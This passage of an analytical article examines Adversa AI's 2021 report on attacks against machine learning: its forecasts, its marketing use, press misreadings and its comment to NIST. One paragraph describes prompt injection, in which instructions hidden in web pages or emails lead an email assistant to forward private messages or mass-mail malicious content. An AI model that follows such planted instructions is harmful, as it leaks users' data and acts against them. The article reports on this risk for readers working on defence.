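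This leaves out training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. Including it makes robustness harder to justify. The calculation also assumes that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A bank can often recover a loan that it approved by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has moved abroad. Robustness is easier to justify when attacks cost more. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same equations put the break-even accuracy at about 86.3%, and at a hundred times as much, about 47%. The 94.05% figure therefore gives little guidance to a company that doesn't know its own $p$ and $c_a$. Raff and colleagues suggest randomly auditing predictions to put an upper limit on $p$.

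They also rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has limited or no inside knowledge, and poisoning unrealistic for the average company. The ratings are their own judgement, so they share some of the weakness of Adversa AI's Transferable Risk. Their case studies also exclude attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay.

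Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose models are used in other companies' products. They expect the list to grow because, as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

None of this shows that companies are prepared. Raff and colleagues write that most companies facing a real risk are not equipped to deal with it. Their alternative to robust models includes risk assessments, audits and human review of model updates, which a company that has done nothing also lacks. Their main disagreement with Adversa AI is over how much of the solution has to be new technology.

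### How the forecasts turned out

Neelou told Dark Reading that attacks on AI would become "as common as spam or ransomware", but gave no date. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. Their own search for incidents suggests that this was far too high. In 2023, Musser and colleagues found that attacks on deep learning had still mostly occurred in research settings, although they expected more. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues reported that attacks under real-world conditions were steadily growing in sophistication and impact, but they gave no overall frequency.

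Whether Neelou's forecast was right depends largely on what counts as an attack on AI. Spammers have been evading learned filters for two decades, so if crude tricks count, attacks were already as common as spam when Neelou made the forecast. If only the methods in the 1,932 papers count, the evidence up to 2025 falls far short of supporting the forecast.

The report's best forecast was about language. Adversa AI wrote that language and autonomy were "less explored" and would become attractive targets as they matured. Language models have since proved vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads and the model follows them. The attacker can hide these instructions in a web page or an email.

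Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that could make an email assistant forward private messages, or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's contacts. The danger is greater with agents, which can run code and use other tools. Because current defences don't give full protection, the researchers advise designers to assume that an injection may succeed. Adversa AI foresaw the target of these attacks but not the method. The most similar attack in its top ten is reprogramming, which makes a model do a job it wasn't built for. Reprogramming came last, with 0.2%.

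Adversa AI was also right that security rules for AI would multiply. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to address data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. In the United States, NIST has published several guidance documents on AI risks, though its guidance on attacks is voluntary.

Predicting new start-ups was safe, since Neelou and Polyakov date the first ones to 2018 in their slides. Later examples include Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. The forecast of a $2–6 billion market by 2025 can't be checked because Adversa AI cites no source and doesn't say whether the market includes consulting or companies' own spending, and because the top of the range is three times the bottom.

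Adversa AI also expected AI security to become mainstream soon, because other security fields had taken about ten years to go from first academic ideas to full adoption. But its timeline starts in 2004, so by this rule AI security should have become mainstream around 2014. In the executive summary, Polyakov and Neelou warn that AI "cannot succeed without trust" and might face another "AI winter", a period of collapsing interest and funding. If Gekker and colleagues are right, companies and governments have instead adopted AI rapidly without waiting for its security to improve.

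## How the company, the press and a US consultation used the report

Adversa AI used the report to introduce itself to customers. On 3 May 2021, twelve days after publishing it, the company posted a newsletter, *Towards trusted AI Week 17* (2021), with the subtitle "Adversa entering the market". The company was already active in 2020, according to a June 2026 index of its website, which lists talks, awards and weekly digests from that year.

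### The report as marketing

Version 1.1 promotes the company's mailing list in boxes on four pages, which preview the findings for 2020 and link to a sign-up page for the follow-up report. The last page repeats the invitation. The links include campaign tags, labels in a web address that let a company count the visitors who came from a particular document. This is routine for a business publication.

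The advice also closely matches the company's services. In the press release, Adversa AI offers support for the "entire AI Security Lifecycle", from awareness and risk assessment to running full security programmes, so the report's four-stage lifecycle also describes what the company sells. In their slides for the HITB security conference, Neelou and Polyakov recommend awareness, assessment and assurance as the next three steps, and the company's website has pages called Secure AI Awareness, Secure AI Assessment and Secure AI Assurance. The advice may still be good, but managers who follow it should know that Adversa AI sells the services it recommends.

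Adversa AI also uses several of the experts' comments as testimonials on its website, including Biggio's warning about the weakest link in the security chain. That comment is about AI in general and doesn't mention Adversa AI or its work.

Polyakov and Neelou then presented the research at conferences, giving at least four talks by October 2021. Their slides at HITB in May linked to the report three times and ended with the mailing list. Adversa AI's *Adversa at Machine Learning Week 2021* (2021) describes Polyakov's talk in June, for which the company reused Neelou's statement from the press release almost word for word. In August Neelou had an hour at the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that meets at the DEF CON conference. AI Village's schedule (2021) lists the talk as "The Real History of Adversarial Machine Learning", on Saturday the 7th. Neelou spoke again on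 8 October, according to Adversa AI's *The History of Hacking AI Systems Talk at Hacktivity*.

Adversa AI's language became stronger over time. The press release and version 1.1 used "woefully", "alarmingly" and "terrifyingly", but gave no measurement that would help a reader choose between these words. *Adversa at DEFCON AI Village 2021* (2021) later described most machine learning systems that affect human lives as "catastrophically insecure", and a page about the security lifecycle on the company's website describes companies as "catastrophically unprepared".

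The June 2026 index lists the 2021 report, but none of its pages or downloads is identifiable as the promised report on 2020. Two of the downloads are called only "Direct Report PDF (Private)", so one of them could be that report. Polyakov and Neelou did give newer totals in their HITB slides, and the company ran a weekly digest of attack research from May 2021.

The 2021 report has also become harder to find. By October 2026 its old address led to Adversa AI's *Resource Center*, a list of eight items, the oldest from July 2025. In June the index had still given that address for the report. The last page of version 1.1 has a link for getting the latest version, which now leads to a list that starts with a guide to choosing an AI security vendor.

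### Where the press release goes further

The press release differs from version 1.1 in several places. The first edition may have been closer to the release, so some of the differences could come from later corrections to the report.

| Subject | Press release | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable systems | Every one of the "top 60" models in common use has at least one vulnerability | Papers describe attacks on some 58 kinds of application |
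| China | May overtake the United States in the following years | No such forecast |
| Most papers per person | Switzerland, Singapore, Israel | Singapore, Switzerland, Israel |
| Industry with 13% of research attacks | "Autonomous" | Automotive; autonomy is a separate area with 4% |
| Papers studied | More than 2,000, from 2010 to the present | 1,932, from 2010 to 2019 |
| Bias | Interest in testing AI for security and bias is growing exponentially | Leaves out fairness papers unless they cover attacks or defences |
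| Protection | The report reveals "effective countermeasures" | Reliable AI security products don't exist yet |

The "top 60" claim is the most serious difference. The report uses "application" to mean a task such as face recognition, which many different models can do. One published attack on a face recognition model doesn't show that the others are vulnerable. Adversa AI's methodology also describes only sorting papers, not testing models.

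The 60 is probably the 58 applications rounded up, though the company doesn't explain the number. If so, the figure had to be 100%, because the list included only applications that someone had published an attack on.

The claim could still be true. Szegedy and colleagues fooled every network they studied, and someone who attacked 60 common models in 2021 would probably have broken most of them. But showing this requires running the attacks, as Adversa AI did for a May 2026 report that ranks 100 model configurations from 17 vendors after 24,956 test attacks.

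To support its forecast about China, the release says that Chinese research is growing at a higher rate. Readers can't judge the forecast from the figures in version 1.1, which has no growth rates by country, only the ten-year shares of 47.0% for the United States and 13.5% for China. If those shares reflect yearly output, Chinese output would have to grow about 28% faster than American output every year to catch up in five years. That was possible in such a young field, and the gap may have been smaller than it looked, because Adversa AI expected it was undercounting Chinese papers.

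The release also puts the growth of real-world incidents and the most studied industries in one bullet, though they are separate points in the executive summary of version 1.1. The bullet mentions the growing incidents first and then lists the internet (23%), cybersecurity (17%) and biometrics (16%). These percentages are shares of research attacks, but a journalist could easily mistake them for shares of incidents.

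### What journalists made of it

Help Net Security published the first article, *AI industry alarmingly unprepared for real-world attacks*, on 26 April 2021, according to Vumetric's 2021 repost under the same title. The article mostly reproduces the press release. It repeats all six highlights, including the "top 60" claim and the "autonomous" industry, and quotes Rochford, Neelou and Polyakov, with no comment from outside the company. It does identify Rochford as an adviser to Adversa.

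The organisers of the HITB conference also posted part of the press release on their news site, under the title *New report provides petrospective, predictions, and analysis on the security of AI*. The software vendor Formtek wrote on its blog that a report by Adversa "found" a vulnerability in every one of the top 60 models, which presented an unexplained line in the press release as a research finding.

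Dark Reading did more of its own reporting. It correctly described the 65% figure for computer vision as a share of papers, and it included Neelou's admission that attacks were not yet numerous. Its main error was that it attributed the preliminary 2020 paper count to 2019.

Neelou also told Dark Reading that most of the corpus came from academia, but that it included attacks on smart devices, online services and the interfaces of large technology companies. This is the company's best argument for taking the paper counts seriously, because an attack on a live commercial service shows a real weakness even when a researcher carries it out. In version 1.1, Adversa AI mentions "hundreds of attacks on real-world applications" in the papers of 2019, but doesn't list them or separate attacks on live services from attacks on laboratory copies.

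The article's outside source was Gary McGraw, co-founder and director of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. His institute had identified 78 threats to machine learning systems, and he advised companies to consider which of them apply while they are still writing the software. The article presents adversarial attacks as only one type of threat among many. This somewhat overstates the contrast with Adversa AI, because two of the institute's top threats, data poisoning and data exfiltration, are also in the report's top ten or its three classes. The total of 78 also depends partly on how finely the threats are divided, and a list that Mitre, Microsoft and others had released in late 2020 has 16 categories.

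McGraw's point is still a useful correction, because a company that planned its defences around the report's percentages would spend most of its effort on evasion, which dominates the research. It would also miss the risk that a badly built system will lead to poor business decisions without any attacker, a subject Adversa AI deliberately left out of its corpus.

Adversa AI then used the article in its own publicity. Its 3 May newsletter has an item under Dark Reading's headline that begins by recommending the company's "massive report". The item quotes Neelou's forecast about spam and ransomware but leaves out the admission that attacks were still rare and all of McGraw's comments. A security research portal's summary of the Dark Reading article kept the admission.

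Biometric Update's *Research into making AI safe soars* was the most critical coverage and also contained the worst misreadings. It calls computer vision the most vulnerable part of AI, describes vision's 65% as a share of "exploits involving AI", and presents the three most studied industries as those "most attractive to criminals right now". It also says that hackers mainly want to manipulate how AI behaves. The figures behind these statements cover only research. The article also says that 3,500 papers came from the last two years of the period, but that is roughly the total for all eleven years.

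Adversa AI had warned against some of this by stating in the methodology that it was measuring research interest. But the methodology is on page 23, and on the pages with the figures the company used titles such as "AI Industries Under Attacks" and called computer vision the "most popular AI victim". The company shares the blame, because a reporter who worked from the charts and headings would probably have made the same mistake.

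Yet Biometric Update also noted, correctly, that the report was part of Adversa's marketing and that sizable portions rested on the opinions of the company's own team. The site's suggested remedy, "more hard statistics", is less convincing, because the report already has plenty. Only incident records or tests of deployed systems could have supported the claims about criminals.

The Daily Swig, a web security news site, covered the report on 27 April, according to PortSwigger's *Latest machine learning (ML) security news*. Scherlund (2021) reposted extracts the next day in *Machine learning security vulnerabilities are a growing threat to the web*. In them, Neelou says there are no efficient defenses, a slightly stronger claim than the "almost no efficient defenses" in version 1.1 of the report.

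Neelou also explained the problem to The Daily Swig better than the report's closing page does. Neelou said that under the usual division of work, nobody is responsible for AI security. Cybersecurity teams overlook it because it differs from what they know, people working on responsible AI often consider it outside their job, and AI engineers haven't yet solved ordinary testing. A company could fix this division of work before anyone invents a reliable defence.

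### The submission to NIST

In July 2021 NIST asked the public for advice on a planned voluntary framework for managing AI risks (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2021). Adversa AI replied on 14 September, a day before the deadline. In *Comment on FR Doc # 2021-16176*, Neelou and Polyakov (2021) recommended their report as the source of two "essential resources", the security lifecycle and a "Map of Trustworthy AI".

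The attached document, *Adversa’s Comments for the NIST AI RMF*, proposes that NIST name awareness of risks as a condition for managing them and arrange the many terms for trustworthy AI in a clear hierarchy with definitions. It also proposes that NIST cover every stage of development, from first ideas to maintenance, as a continuing process. The document leaves out the report's statistics and its claim that the industry is terrifyingly unprepared. Neelou and Polyakov cite only unnamed "reports" for the claim that companies often mismanage AI risks because they are unaware of them.

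The map sorts nine characteristics into three groups:

| Group | What it describes | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI | How systems operate in normal conditions | Robustness, accountability, transparency |
| Resilient AI | How systems operate under attack | Security, privacy, safety |
| Responsible AI | How systems comply with social norms | Fairness, ethics, sustainability |

The nine characteristics were already in the report, where Adversa AI says it collected them from governmental, business and academic works, which it doesn't name. The map isn't based on the count of 1,932 papers, which concerns only security, one of the nine. For the submission, Neelou and Polyakov added explanations of the three groups and a reason for having them. Different teams manage different risks, so the terms should help a company find the right team. This idea, probably the most practical in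 the submission, follows from Neelou's complaint in The Daily Swig that nobody is responsible for AI security.

Neelou and Polyakov define safety as preventing harm to living beings or the environment, and they put it in the group for operation in adversarial conditions. But the Tesla crashes among the report's incidents were safety failures without an attacker. A company that used the map to assign work could end up giving crash prevention to a team that looks for hackers.

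NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. It later described the framework as a process for addressing AI risks "continually throughout the AI lifecycle", which resembles the third proposal. But NIST's original notice already covered the design, development, use and evaluation of AI systems. Adversa AI had also partly adapted its lifecycle from NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, so some resemblance was likely whether or not NIST took the company's advice.

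NIST had also listed several of the characteristics on Adversa AI's map before the company made its submission. Route Fifty's *NIST seeks input on AI risk management framework* (2021) quotes the list that NIST published in July, seven weeks earlier. That list included privacy, robustness, safety and security, with "resilience" in brackets after security. It also included reliability, explainability and the reduction of harmful bias, which are close to other terms on the map. Adversa AI added accountability, ethics and sustainability but left out accuracy, which was on NIST's list. Any later overlap on the shared terms is therefore no evidence that the company influenced NIST. Another government or standards body may have cited the report, but its only documented use in policy is by Adversa AI itself.
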